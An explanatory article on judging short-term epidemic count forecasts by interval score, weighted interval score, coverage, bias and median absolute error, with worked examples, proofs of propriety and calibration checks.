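# Judging short-term forecasts of counts by interval score, coverage, bias and median absolute error

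## Forecasts of counts and the four measures used to judge them

Short-term forecasts of counts predict how many events will happen in the near future, such as hospital admissions next week or deaths two weeks from now. In epidemic forecasting, this usually means the next one to four weeks. Forecasters normally issue a median with intervals around it, so judging a forecast means assessing both. The four main measures are the interval score, the coverage of the intervals, bias, and the absolute error of the median. They are sensitive to different faults, and the same models can rank differently depending on the measure.

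The ranking matters because people act on the forecasts. Hospitals use forecasts of admissions to buy supplies, schedule elective procedures and arrange extra staff, according to *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### Reading a forecast

Suppose a team forecasts next week's hospital admissions in one region. The forecast has a median of 60, a 50% interval from 50 to 72, and a 90% interval from 40 to 90.

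The target is the quantity the team is trying to predict, here the number of admissions in that region in that week. The horizon is the time between issuing the forecast and the date it refers to, here one week. Uncertainty generally grows with the horizon, so evaluators often report results separately for each horizon.

The five numbers summarise a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible count (0, 1, 2 and so on). Even the most likely count usually has a small probability. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, give the example of a dengue forecast for Singapore in which the most likely outcome, 25 cases, has a probability of only 10%. They also point out that a single "best" number can mislead. If a disease will either fade out or cause a large epidemic, the mean of the distribution may describe a medium-sized outbreak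 that hardly anyone expects.

A predictive quantile is the value that the count should fall at or below with a stated probability. In the example the 0.05 quantile is 40, so the team forecasts about a 5% chance of 40 admissions or fewer. The 0.25 quantile is 50, the 0.5 quantile (the median) is 60, the 0.75 quantile is 72 and the 0.95 quantile is 90. A hospital manager preparing for a bad week might plan for 90 admissions rather than 60.

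A central prediction interval is the range between two quantiles that leaves equal probability on each side. The 90% interval leaves 5% below 40 and 5% above 90, and the 50% interval leaves 25% on each side. The percentage is the interval's nominal level. Over many forecasts, about 90 of every 100 intervals at the 90% level should contain the count that later occurs. A single week with 95 admissions would therefore not show that the team had misjudged its uncertainty.

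Evaluators compare forecasts with the counts that hospitals or health departments report, and these institutions may later revise their counts. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, describe some revisions to the pandemic data as quite substantial. A forecast can therefore score better or worse depending on when the evaluator downloads the data.

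### What is special about counts

Counts of admissions or deaths differ in several ways from the quantities in many textbook forecasting examples, which are assumed to vary smoothly and symmetrically around their mean.

Counts are whole numbers, which hardly matters when they are in the hundreds. But in a small place where two or three deaths are expected, the cumulative probability jumps noticeably from one count to the next. An interval then rarely holds exactly 90% of the probability, which makes coverage harder to interpret.

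Counts also cannot be negative. A symmetric interval around a small median can easily extend below zero, and Lauer and colleagues consider a forecast of negative incidence invalid. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) reports that the forecast hubs described below rejected negative predictions and quantiles in the wrong order.

Counts cannot fall below zero but have no comparable upper limit, so the distribution tends to be skewed to the right, stretching further above the median than below it. In the example forecast, the 90% interval reaches 20 below the median and 30 above. In mid-October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) put US hospital admissions for the week ending October 24 at about 3,600, with an interval from 2,500 to 5,800, so the upper end was twice as far from the central figure as the lower end.

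Finally, counts vary more when they are larger. Lauer and colleagues note that incidence is both higher and more variable near a seasonal peak than in the quiet months, so forecast errors grow with the counts. Forecasts can be very uncertain when an epidemic is about to take off. For the week ending November 28, 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 US admissions. An error of 1,000 would be small for that forecast but very large in a region expecting 60 admissions, so it is hard to average errors fairly across places and seasons.

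The negative binomial distribution is a common model for such counts. It gives a probability to every whole number from zero upwards and has two parameters, a mean and a "size". A smaller size means a wider spread. With mean 60 and size 4, the standard deviation is about 31, compared with about 8 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The Poisson is the simplest model of counts.

### Why forecast hubs collect quantiles

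Much of the evidence on these measures comes from forecast hubs, shared platforms to which many teams submit predictions of the same targets in the same format. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the CDC launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Cramer and colleagues report that it held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Every submission carried a time stamp, so outsiders could verify that a team had made its forecast before the outcome was known. Each week the Hub also combined the submissions into a single forecast, called an ensemble. The original repository stopped accepting forecasts in May 2024, and the CDC now coordinates the Hub.

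In earlier influenza contests, the organisers divided the possible outcomes into bins, and each team gave a probability for every bin. This works when everyone knows roughly what range to expect. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that it suited COVID-19 badly because outcomes varied enormously between places and over time, and teams were working under time pressure. Bins ten deaths wide would lump together nearly all the plausible outcomes for a small state, but the whole country would need hundreds of them. Quantiles avoid this problem because the organisers fix the probabilities and the teams supply the counts, so the same probabilities can be used for a region with 60 admissions and a country with 60,000.

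The submission rules of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub set 23 quantile levels for forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. The 0.50 level is the median. The other 22 form 11 central intervals, with the lowest level paired with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. These are the 98% and 95% intervals, and those from 90% down to 10% in steps of 10 percentage points. The example forecast includes only five of the 23 levels, which give a median and two intervals.

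Case forecasts required only seven quantile levels: the median and the two ends of the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. The Hub accepted case forecasts for more than 3,000 counties, and Cramer and colleagues describe the shorter list as a compromise on the amount of data. Three intervals describe the distribution in less detail than 11.

Quantiles also lose information. A 0.99 quantile of 120 admissions shows that the team gives about a 1% chance to anything higher, but not whether those higher values are likely to be near 130 or near 1,000. Outcomes this extreme are not rare across a whole hub. Bracher and colleagues point out that with more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model will on average have about one observation a week outside its 98% intervals. The influenza contests used the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability given to the observed outcome.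 Quantiles do not determine that probability, so hubs needed other scores.

The format also omits how targets are related. Four weekly forecasts cannot simply be added to get a forecast of the month's total, because they do not record whether a high count in the first week makes a high count in the second more likely. Some hubs now also accept simulated outcomes, which can preserve these relationships. *Tools for Scoring and Evaluating Hubverse Model Outputs*, by Krystalli, Reich and colleagues, provides software that scores both formats.

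### Calibration, sharpness and proper scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a team is well calibrated, the count falls inside its 90% intervals about 90% of the time, and at or below its 0.25 quantile about a quarter of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distribution is. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) describes calibration as a property of the forecasts and observations together, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. An evaluator can therefore measure sharpness before the week begins.

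A good forecast needs both calibration and sharpness. If weekly admissions in the example region were between 10 and 200 in 90% of past winter weeks, a forecaster who issues that interval every week may be well calibrated over a winter, but gives the hospital almost nothing to plan with. The team with the interval from 40 to 90 is much sharper. Its forecasts are clearly better if intervals like that one contain the count 90% of the time. If they contain it only 60% of the time, they are too narrow, and the manager who prepared for 90 admissions will run out of beds too often. The usual aim, which Held and Meyer quote from the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, is to "maximize sharpness subject to calibration".

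A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An improper rule can reward them for reporting something else, as in the CDC's influenza contests. For the week in which the season would peak, the contests scored the total probability that a team had given to the true week and the weeks on either side of it. If a forecaster believes that the peak will come in week 5 with probability 50%, and in week 4 or week 6 with probability 25% each, an honest report scores 100% if the peak comes in week 5 but only 75% if it comes in week 4 or 6. Putting all the probability on week 5 scores 100% in every case, but makes the forecast a worse guide to the season. Lauer and colleagues doubt that improper rules change the relative standing of models dramatically, but they still advise against them because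 the best-scoring forecast may be one that the forecaster has distorted.

### The four measures

Suppose admissions in the example come to 80. The 90% interval contains 80, but the 50% interval has an upper limit 8 below it. The median is 20 too low. Each measure uses a different part of this information.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Interval score, and the weighted interval score that combines several intervals with the median | How narrow were the intervals, and how far outside them did the count fall? | As a single total, whether width or misses caused a poor score, and whether the misses were high or low |
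| Coverage | Did the intervals contain the count as often as their level implies? | The width of the intervals and the distance of the misses |
| Bias | Did the forecasts tend to be too low or too high? | The size of the error in admissions or deaths |
| Absolute error of the median | How far was the median from the count? | The direction of the error and all the stated uncertainty |

Coverage and bias are informative over many targets but not very informative for a single one, because one interval either contains the count or does not, and one forecast that is too low may be bad luck. The absolute error is meaningful for one target, but evaluators must decide how to summarise the errors from many. The median absolute error is the middle value of the errors, and the mean absolute error is their average. For errors of 2, 5 and 50 admissions, the median absolute error is 5 and the mean is 19.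 The median of the errors is separate from the median of a forecast, which marks the forecast's centre.

Evaluators routinely compute all four measures. When a hub scores quantile forecasts, an October 2026 version of the software from Krystalli and colleagues returns the weighted interval score, interval coverage, bias and the absolute error of the median by default. It provides no rule for when the measures conflict, as they sometimes do. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* of influenza forecasts, the models with high coverage often, but not always, had the best weighted interval scores.

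One view is that a single proper score should decide between models, because it combines calibration and sharpness and gives forecasters no reason to distort their forecasts. With a list of separate measures, forecasters can each choose the one on which their own model does best. Another view puts calibration first, following the order in Gneiting and Raftery's phrase, because a hospital cannot properly use intervals that don't contain the outcome as often as they are supposed to, however good the average score. There is also a case for reporting the direction and size of errors separately. A model that is always 20 admissions too low has the same average absolute error as one that misses by 20 in both directions, but only the first would repeatedly leave a hospital short of beds, and its makers could correct it by shifting the forecast upwards.

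## The view that one proper score should decide: the interval score

Choosing one measure before the season stops each team from citing whichever measure suits its own model. But teams may then tailor their forecasts to the chosen measure, so it should be a proper score, which does not reward them for distorting their forecasts.

*Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not the scores influence the forecasters. An improper score can give a model with wrong probabilities a better average than a model with the correct ones, and more data will then make the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice. Under a proper score, no model has a better expected score than the one with the correct probabilities.

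The interval score is a simple proper score for forecasts in the hubs' format. It combines the width of an interval and the size of its misses into one number, so evaluators do not have to decide case by case how much extra width to accept for fewer misses.

### Where the score comes from

The idea comes from decision theory. *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals* (Landon and Singpurwalla, 2007) follows a 1972 paper by Winkler in adding two losses, one for the width of an interval and one for failing to contain the outcome. Its example is a university that must set money aside for returning second-year students, where a wide interval ties up funds and a narrow one risks bad budgeting.

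Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the interval score to Winkler and to Dunsmore's 1968 paper *A Bayesian approach to calibration*. Dunsmore's title can confuse readers today because "calibration" in that literature meant inverse regression, which estimates the unknown input that produced a measured output. The abstract of Williford, Carter and Field's *A further look at the Bayesian approach to calibration* (1979) makes this meaning clear.

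Gneiting and Raftery derived the interval score from a general theory of scores for quantiles. They treated scores as rewards, so their version has a minus sign and higher is better. Their 2007 journal article was influential, but most later work has reversed the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Bracher and colleagues adapted the approach to epidemic forecasts in 2021. They stressed that the concepts were not new. An energy forecasting competition had used a version of the weighted score in 2014, and the M4 competition a scaled interval score in 2018.

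### The formula

Take a central interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval and 0.5 for a 50% interval. If the observed count is y, the score is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is l − y if the count is below the interval, y − u if it is above, and zero if it is inside. Lower scores are better.

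The factor 2/α is 20 for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval. Missing a 90% interval by one admission therefore adds as much to the score as 20 admissions of extra width. The penalty is larger for the 90% interval because only one count in ten should fall outside it, compared with half for the 50% interval.

In the example forecast, the 90% interval runs from 40 to 90 admissions and the 50% interval from 50 to 72. Suppose the hospitals report 100 admissions. The 90% interval is 50 wide and misses by 10, so it scores 50 + 20 × 10 = 250. The 50% interval is 22 wide and misses by 28, so it scores 22 + 4 × 28 = 134.

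### Why honest quantiles have the best expected score

Let F(x) be the probability, according to the forecaster's own belief, that the count Y will be x or lower. For the moment, treat the count as a quantity that varies smoothly. The expected score of an interval from l to u is

(u − l) + (2/α) × E[max(l − Y, 0)] + (2/α) × E[max(Y − u, 0)]

where E stands for the average under the forecaster's belief. If the forecaster raises u slightly, the interval becomes wider by that amount. The miss becomes smaller by the same amount whenever the count is above u, which happens with probability 1 − F(u). The derivative of the expected score with respect to u is therefore

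1 − (2/α) × (1 − F(u))

The derivative of the expected score with respect to u is zero when F(u) = 1 − α/2, negative for smaller u and positive for larger u, so the expected score is lowest at that point. The same argument for the lower end gives F(l) = α/2. These two quantiles define the central interval, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the quantiles they believe in.

Counts are whole numbers, but the same reasoning applies. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval from 90 to 91 admissions adds 1 to the width and takes 20 off the penalty whenever the count is above 90. The change is worth making only if the forecaster thinks the chance of a count above 90 is more than 5%. If a forecaster stops at 80 to look precise, while believing that there is a 10% chance of more than 80 admissions, the interval is too short, because raising the limit to 81 would add 1 to the width but reduce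 the average penalty by 2. Two meteorologists, Hamill and Wilks, used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and remarked that "a strategy for gaming" it "was not obvious". Gneiting and Raftery point out that they were right, because the score is proper.

The proof covers only two quantiles. If a second team also issues a 90% interval from 40 to 90 but puts its median at 85, the two teams will get the same score whatever the count turns out to be. The score is proper but not strictly proper for the whole predictive distribution, because the true distribution is not the only one with the best expected score.

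### Why a coverage check and a width comparison are not enough

A simpler procedure is to discard the models whose intervals have the wrong coverage, then choose the remaining model with the narrowest intervals. Gneiting and Raftery tested this idea on a simulated series in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts each. The first kind used the true quantiles given the current value. The second was the same interval every time. The third had the smallest average width possible with 95% coverage.

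| 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three intervals pass the coverage check, and the third is the narrowest. But it shrinks to a single point when the next value is most uncertain, which is when a user most needs a range. It offsets the resulting misses by covering more values at other times. The interval score ranks the true quantiles first because it depends on how far each interval misses as well as how often. The simulation shows that the two-step procedure can choose the wrong forecast even with plenty of data, but not how often real epidemic models behave like the third interval.

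### How much is a matter of choice

The interval score is one of many proper scores, so propriety alone is not a reason to choose it over the others. Gneiting and Raftery show that a score for quantiles remains proper if the evaluator first applies any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to the forecasts and the outcome. The true distribution does best on average under any proper score, but two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as the weighted interval score and the logarithmic score sometimes do.

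Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, narrow the choice with two further requirements: adding the same number to the interval and the outcome should not change the score, and the score should treat misses above and below the interval alike. They prove that only the interval score satisfies both, apart from rescaled versions and extra terms that do not depend on the forecast. The first requirement is useful in practice because, as Bracher and colleagues note, a one-week-ahead forecast of new deaths gets the same score as the equivalent forecast of the cumulative total.

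The second requirement is easier to dispute, since running out of beds may be much worse for a hospital than having some empty. In their university example, Landon and Singpurwalla penalised misses on one side four times as heavily as misses on the other, and made the penalty grow with the square of the distance. The best interval was then 62 students wide, with a coverage of about 88%. An organisation that can weigh its misses this precisely could reasonably prefer a score that uses those weights. A hub serves many users who would weigh misses differently, so a symmetric score is a sensible default, though it will not suit every hospital.

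Brehmer and Gneiting also explain why hubs ask for central intervals rather than the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability, which one might prefer, especially for skewed counts. They prove that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no scoring function makes the shortest interval the unique best report. The same is true if hubs ask only for some interval with 90% probability. Evaluators can score intervals properly once they specify which two quantiles the ends should be.

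### From one interval to the weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) extends the test from two quantiles to all those that a team submits. For K intervals and a median m, Bracher and colleagues define it as

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over the K intervals of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

The score is proper for any weights that are not negative, so honesty does not depend on the choice of α/2. These weights have a simple effect, however. Multiplying an interval score by α/2 gives

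(α/2) × width + distance outside the interval

so one admission of miss counts the same at every level, and only the cost of width changes. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, start from this form of the cost, in which α sets the rate of exchange between precision and error. They reach the same result as the proof above: the best interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile.

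For the example forecast and 100 admissions, the calculation is as follows.

| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval, 40 to 90 | 250 | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| 50% interval, 50 to 72 | 134 | 0.25 | 33.5 |
| Median, 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

The contributions add up to 66. With two intervals, K + ½ is 2.5, so the WIS is 66 / 2.5 = 26.4 admissions. Because the WIS is in the same unit as the forecast, it tends to grow with the counts.

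The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used 11 intervals and the median. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) scores epidemic forecasts with the same 11 levels and weights, and *EpiFlow* (2026), which uses wastewater data to forecast disease, describes the WIS as the de facto standard in its field. Outside epidemiology, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a three-interval version of the score to evaluate AI systems that answer numerical forecasting questions.

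### The WIS as an average of quantile scores

Another way to compute the WIS is to score each quantile separately. The quantile score, also known as the pinball loss, for a quantile q at level τ is

2τ × (y − q) if the count is above q, and 2(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is at or below q

For the 0.95 quantile, the score rises by 1.9 for each admission by which the count exceeds q and by 0.1 for each admission by which it falls below q. The first penalty is 19 times the second, so a forecaster does best by choosing q so that the count is 19 times as likely to be at or below it as above it. For the median, both penalties are 1 per admission, so the quantile score is the absolute error.

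With 100 admissions, all five quantiles in the example are too low.

| Level | Quantile | Distance below 100 | Factor (2τ) | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 60 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 72 | 28 | 1.5 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 10 | 1.9 | 19 |

The scores add up to 132, and 132 / 5 = 26.4, as before. The two calculations always agree, because the two quantile scores at the ends of an interval add up to α times its interval score. For the 90% interval, 6 + 19 = 25, which is 0.1 × 250. For the 50% interval, 25 + 42 = 67, which is 0.5 × 134. Multiplying the top and bottom of the WIS formula by 2 therefore gives the sum of all the quantile scores divided by 2K + 1, the number of quantiles. The weights α/2 are the ones that give every submitted quantile equal importance.

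Some authors leave out the factor 2 in the quantile score. The 2014 energy competition did so, and its scores are therefore half of what the WIS would be. This doesn't affect rankings, but evaluators should check the convention before comparing figures from different publications.

### The link to the ranked probability score

The WIS approximates a score for complete distributions. For counts, this is the ranked probability score:

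sum over x = 0, 1, 2, … of (F(x) − outcome at x)²

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x or fewer events, and the "outcome at x" is 1 if the observed count was x or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast for a small county gives a 50% chance of no deaths, 30% of one death and 20% of two, and one person dies. At x = 0 the forecast probability is 0.5 and the outcome is 0, so the squared difference is 0.25. At x = 1 the probability is 0.8 and the outcome is 1, so the squared difference is 0.04. From x = 2 onwards both are 1 and the difference is zero, so the score is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

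To see why the score is proper, let p be the true probability of a count of x or lower, and f the reported probability. The expected contribution at x is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Its derivative with respect to f is 2(f − p), so the best report is f = p. This holds at every possible count, so the score assesses the whole distribution, and only the true distribution has the best expected score. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum, which gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Matheson and Winkler introduced it in 1976, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* describes it as strictly proper.

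The CRPS is the average of the quantile scores over all levels between 0 and 1. The WIS averages over only the submitted levels, so the two scores are close when there are many evenly spaced levels. The 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub include extra ones near 0 and 1, which gives the tails slightly more weight than in the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues compared the two scores for 26 models from the 2016–17 influenza season and found almost perfect agreement. In another illustration, with a single skewed distribution, even three intervals approximated the CRPS well.

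The approximation is limited because the submitted quantiles don't determine how far the distribution's tails extend. Bosse (2026) calls the WIS strictly proper in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, the documentation of a software package for evaluating forecasts. This is true for the quantiles, as long as each has only one correct value, but not for the whole distribution.

### The link to the absolute error

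If a team puts all its probability on one number, every quantile equals that number, and the WIS becomes the absolute error. Evaluators can therefore score interval forecasts and single-number forecasts on the same scale.

In the example, a team that forecast exactly 60 admissions would score 40 if 100 people were admitted, compared with 26.4 for the team with intervals. If exactly 60 people were admitted, the single number would score 0 and the intervals would score 3.2, a penalty for their width. The single number does better only if the count is within 4 admissions of 60. Reporting uncertainty therefore always adds a small penalty, but it improves the score greatly when the median is badly wrong.

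The WIS also rises more steeply the further the count is from the median. Each extra admission above 60 adds 0.2 to the score until the count reaches 72, the upper end of the 50% interval. Each one then adds 0.6 up to 90, the upper end of the 90% interval, and 1 beyond that. The score for the 90% interval alone is 50 for any count from 40 to 90, and each admission above 90 adds 20. In influenza forecasts, Bracher and colleagues also found that the score for a single 80% interval penalized large errors heavily but did not change with small ones, while the WIS responded to both.

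### The objection that one number hides why a model lost

A score of 26.4 does not show what was wrong with a forecast. A second team with a median of 100, a 50% interval from 40 to 200 and a 90% interval from 5 to 525 would also have a WIS of 26.4 if 100 people were admitted. The first team's forecast was confident and much too low, which would have misled a manager. The second team's median was exactly right, but its intervals were so wide that a hospital could hardly plan with them, so the two teams need to make different changes.

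Supporters of a single score reply that evaluators can rank models by the total and then split it into three parts:

- dispersion, the weighted widths of the intervals
- overprediction, the penalties for counts below the intervals or the median
- underprediction, the penalties for counts above them

For the first team, the weighted widths are 0.05 × 50 + 0.25 × 22 = 8, and dividing by 2.5 gives a dispersion of 3.2. The median misses by 40, with weight ½, and the intervals miss by 28 and 10, so the underprediction is (20 + 28 + 10) / 2.5 = 23.2. Overprediction is zero. For the second team, all 26.4 points are dispersion. The parts add up to the score for every forecast, so their averages over a season add up to the average score, and an evaluator can show them as stacked bars.

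The terms "overprediction" and "underprediction" describe the forecast, so a count below the interval means overprediction. The terms are easy to reverse. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) gives the correct formula but labels the penalty for low observations "underprediction". Readers should check how a paper defines the penalties before concluding that a model's forecasts tend to be too low.

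The split answers much of the objection, as long as the parts serve only to explain a ranking. Ranking teams by any one part would be unsafe, because a team can reduce its dispersion to zero by submitting a single number, and can avoid all overprediction by always forecasting zero deaths.

Bracher and colleagues compare forecasts of the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in the 2016–17 influenza season. One model, KCDE, had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points, and another, SARIMA, had 0.35. Their intervals were similarly wide on average, so SARIMA's worse score came mainly from larger penalties, because observations fell outside its intervals more often or by a greater distance.

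### What the split does not show

The three parts do not show whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the same influenza example, KCDE's 80% intervals contained every observation and SARIMA's contained 88%. KCDE had the better score, but its coverage was further from 80%. The bars show KCDE's smaller penalties, but a reader could not tell from them that its 80% intervals had never missed.

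Large penalties also don't show that a model is badly calibrated, since even a perfect 90% interval should miss 10% of the time, and each miss adds a penalty. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, simulated 1,000 outcomes and scored several kinds of 90% interval. A forecaster who always issued the same well-calibrated interval had an average score of 5.92, made up of 4.65 for width and 1.27 for penalties. An "unfocused" forecaster, who mixed the true distribution with a shifted one, scored 4.56, with 3.68 for width and 0.88 for penalties. The unfocused intervals had about the right coverage overall but the wrong probabilities in individual cases. The better-calibrated forecaster had larger penalties because the fixed interval ignored information that would have reduced the uncertainty.

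Allen and colleagues propose a different split that addresses calibration directly:

average interval score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of one fixed interval, taken from the quantiles of all the observed outcomes. To get the other two terms, the evaluator recalibrates the forecasts by estimating the outcome quantiles that went with higher and lower intervals. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the fixed interval. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. When Allen and colleagues applied this to eight prediction methods on three standard datasets, every method had roughly the right coverage, but none had a miscalibration term of zero. On the smallest dataset, most methods scored worse than the fixed interval.

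This split needs much more data. Allen and colleagues recommend an effective sample of at least 500 forecasts. A hub can collect 500 forecasts from one model in a few months, but counts in neighbouring states and successive weeks tend to rise and fall together, so the effective sample is smaller. A single state over one winter provides too few forecasts. The method also requires that higher intervals generally go with higher outcomes.

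Two methods can also have similar interval scores but clearly different coverage. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) compares two ways of building intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts. One uses only the size of past forecast errors, and the other also uses their direction. Their interval scores were mostly similar, but the first method's coverage was close to the nominal level, while the second's was often well below it.

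## The view that calibration comes first: coverage of prediction intervals

A hospital that plans with prediction intervals needs to know how often the intervals contain the actual count, and it cannot learn this from an average score. A manager who staffs for 90 admissions, the upper end of the 90% interval in the example forecast, expects to fall short in about one week in 20. If the team's 90% intervals contain only 60% of the counts, and the misses fall equally on both sides, the hospital will fall short in one week in five, or about ten weeks a year instead of two or three.

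The error also distorts decisions that depend on costs. If a missing bed costs 19 times as much as an empty one, the manager should prepare for the 0.95 quantile. But if the team's stated 0.95 quantile is really the 0.80 quantile, the manager will prepare as though a missing bed cost only four times as much as an empty one. The main argument for putting calibration first is that users take the stated probabilities at face value, and most of them cannot correct them.

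### Choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration into a way to evaluate forecasts.

They illustrated why both properties matter with 10,000 simulated outcomes. In each round, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution around that number, with a standard deviation of 1. Four imaginary forecasters predicted the outcome:

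- The ideal forecaster knew the current state and issued the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored the current state and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster mixed the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1.
- Hamill's forecaster, which takes its name from a meteorologist, issued at random a forecast that was too high, too low or too wide.

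| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The widths of the prediction intervals distinguish these forecasters and put them in the same order as the CRPS. Coverage alone does not distinguish them, although every individual forecast from Hamill's forecaster was wrong.

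The procedure has weaker support than it appears from the table, because Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one. They also constructed forecasts that have the right coverage at every level but are sharper, on average, than the true distributions. The narrowest interval in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation was an example of this at a single level.

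A stricter check is to compare the average of all the predictive distributions with the distribution of the observed outcomes. In the simulation, this exposed Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster, but not the climatological forecaster. The forecasts of the first two were too spread out on average. The comparison assumes that outcomes have a stable long-run distribution, which is reasonable for wind or temperature but doubtful for a new epidemic.

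### Computing coverage

Empirical coverage is the share of observations that fell inside the intervals of one nominal level, counting the ends as inside:

coverage = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u) / (number of forecasts)

The software documentation *get coverage* also defines coverage deviation as the actual coverage minus the desired coverage. If a team's 90% intervals contained the count in 39 of 50 weeks, the coverage is 78% and the deviation is −12 percentage points.

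A model with negative deviations at every level is overconfident because its intervals are too narrow, while one with positive deviations at every level is underconfident. Deviations can also differ between levels. Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. One standard statistical model's 90% intervals contained 90.4% of the observations, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. Its 90% intervals were therefore about the right width, but its 50% intervals were too wide. An evaluator who checked only the 90% level would have missed this.

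Interval coverage does not show whether the misses fell above or below the interval. If all the misses of a 90% interval are above it, the coverage may still be exactly 90%, but a hospital that prepares for the upper end will fall short twice as often as it expects. Evaluators can detect this with quantile coverage, the share of observations at or below each predictive quantile. In this example, it would be 0% for the 0.05 quantile and 90% for the 0.95 quantile.

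### Whole numbers make honest intervals cover too much

Suppose a small county expects one death next week, and the forecaster correctly uses a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The probability is 37% for no deaths, 37% for one and 18% for two. The 0.25 quantile is 0, because the chance of no deaths is more than 25%. The 0.75 quantile is 2, because the chance of at most one death is 74%, just under 75%. The central 50% interval therefore runs from 0 to 2 and contains the outcome 92% of the time.

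The forecast is perfect, yet its coverage deviation is +42 points. No central interval of whole numbers has a smaller deviation here, because the next narrower choice, from 0 to 1, leaves more than 25% of the probability above its upper end. The deviation is smaller at high levels, where the 90% interval from 0 to 3 covers 98%.

With quantiles defined in this way, a central interval from a correct forecast distribution leaves a probability of at most α/2 on each side, so its expected coverage is never below the nominal level. Where counts are small, high coverage may therefore be due to rounding rather than underconfidence, but rounding cannot explain low coverage.

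Wolffram (2025), in *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, describes a remedy that uses two shares for each quantile. Lower coverage is the share of observations strictly below the quantile, and upper coverage is the share at or below it. A set of quantile forecasts passes if the nominal level lies between the two. The county forecast passes at every level:

| Level | Quantile | Chance of a count below it | Chance of a count at or below it |
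|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 37% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 74% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 92% | 98% |

A coverage plot shows these shares for all levels at once. The horizontal axis gives the nominal level, and a vertical bar at each level runs from the lower to the upper coverage. The bars of a calibrated model cross the diagonal. If a model's intervals are too narrow, its bars lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. If a model's forecasts are generally too low, its bars lie below the diagonal throughout.

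Wolffram drew such plots for forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States. For the whole country, the count hardly ever equalled a submitted quantile, so the lower and upper coverage were the same. For Vermont, which had few deaths, the two differed greatly. One ensemble was consistent with calibration in Vermont when both were considered, but an evaluator who used only one would have misjudged it.

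### Histograms of the probability integral transform

Another common check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of a value at or below the one that occurred. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance to values up to and including the observed one, the PIT value is 0.3. For a continuous quantity, the PIT values of an ideal forecaster are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

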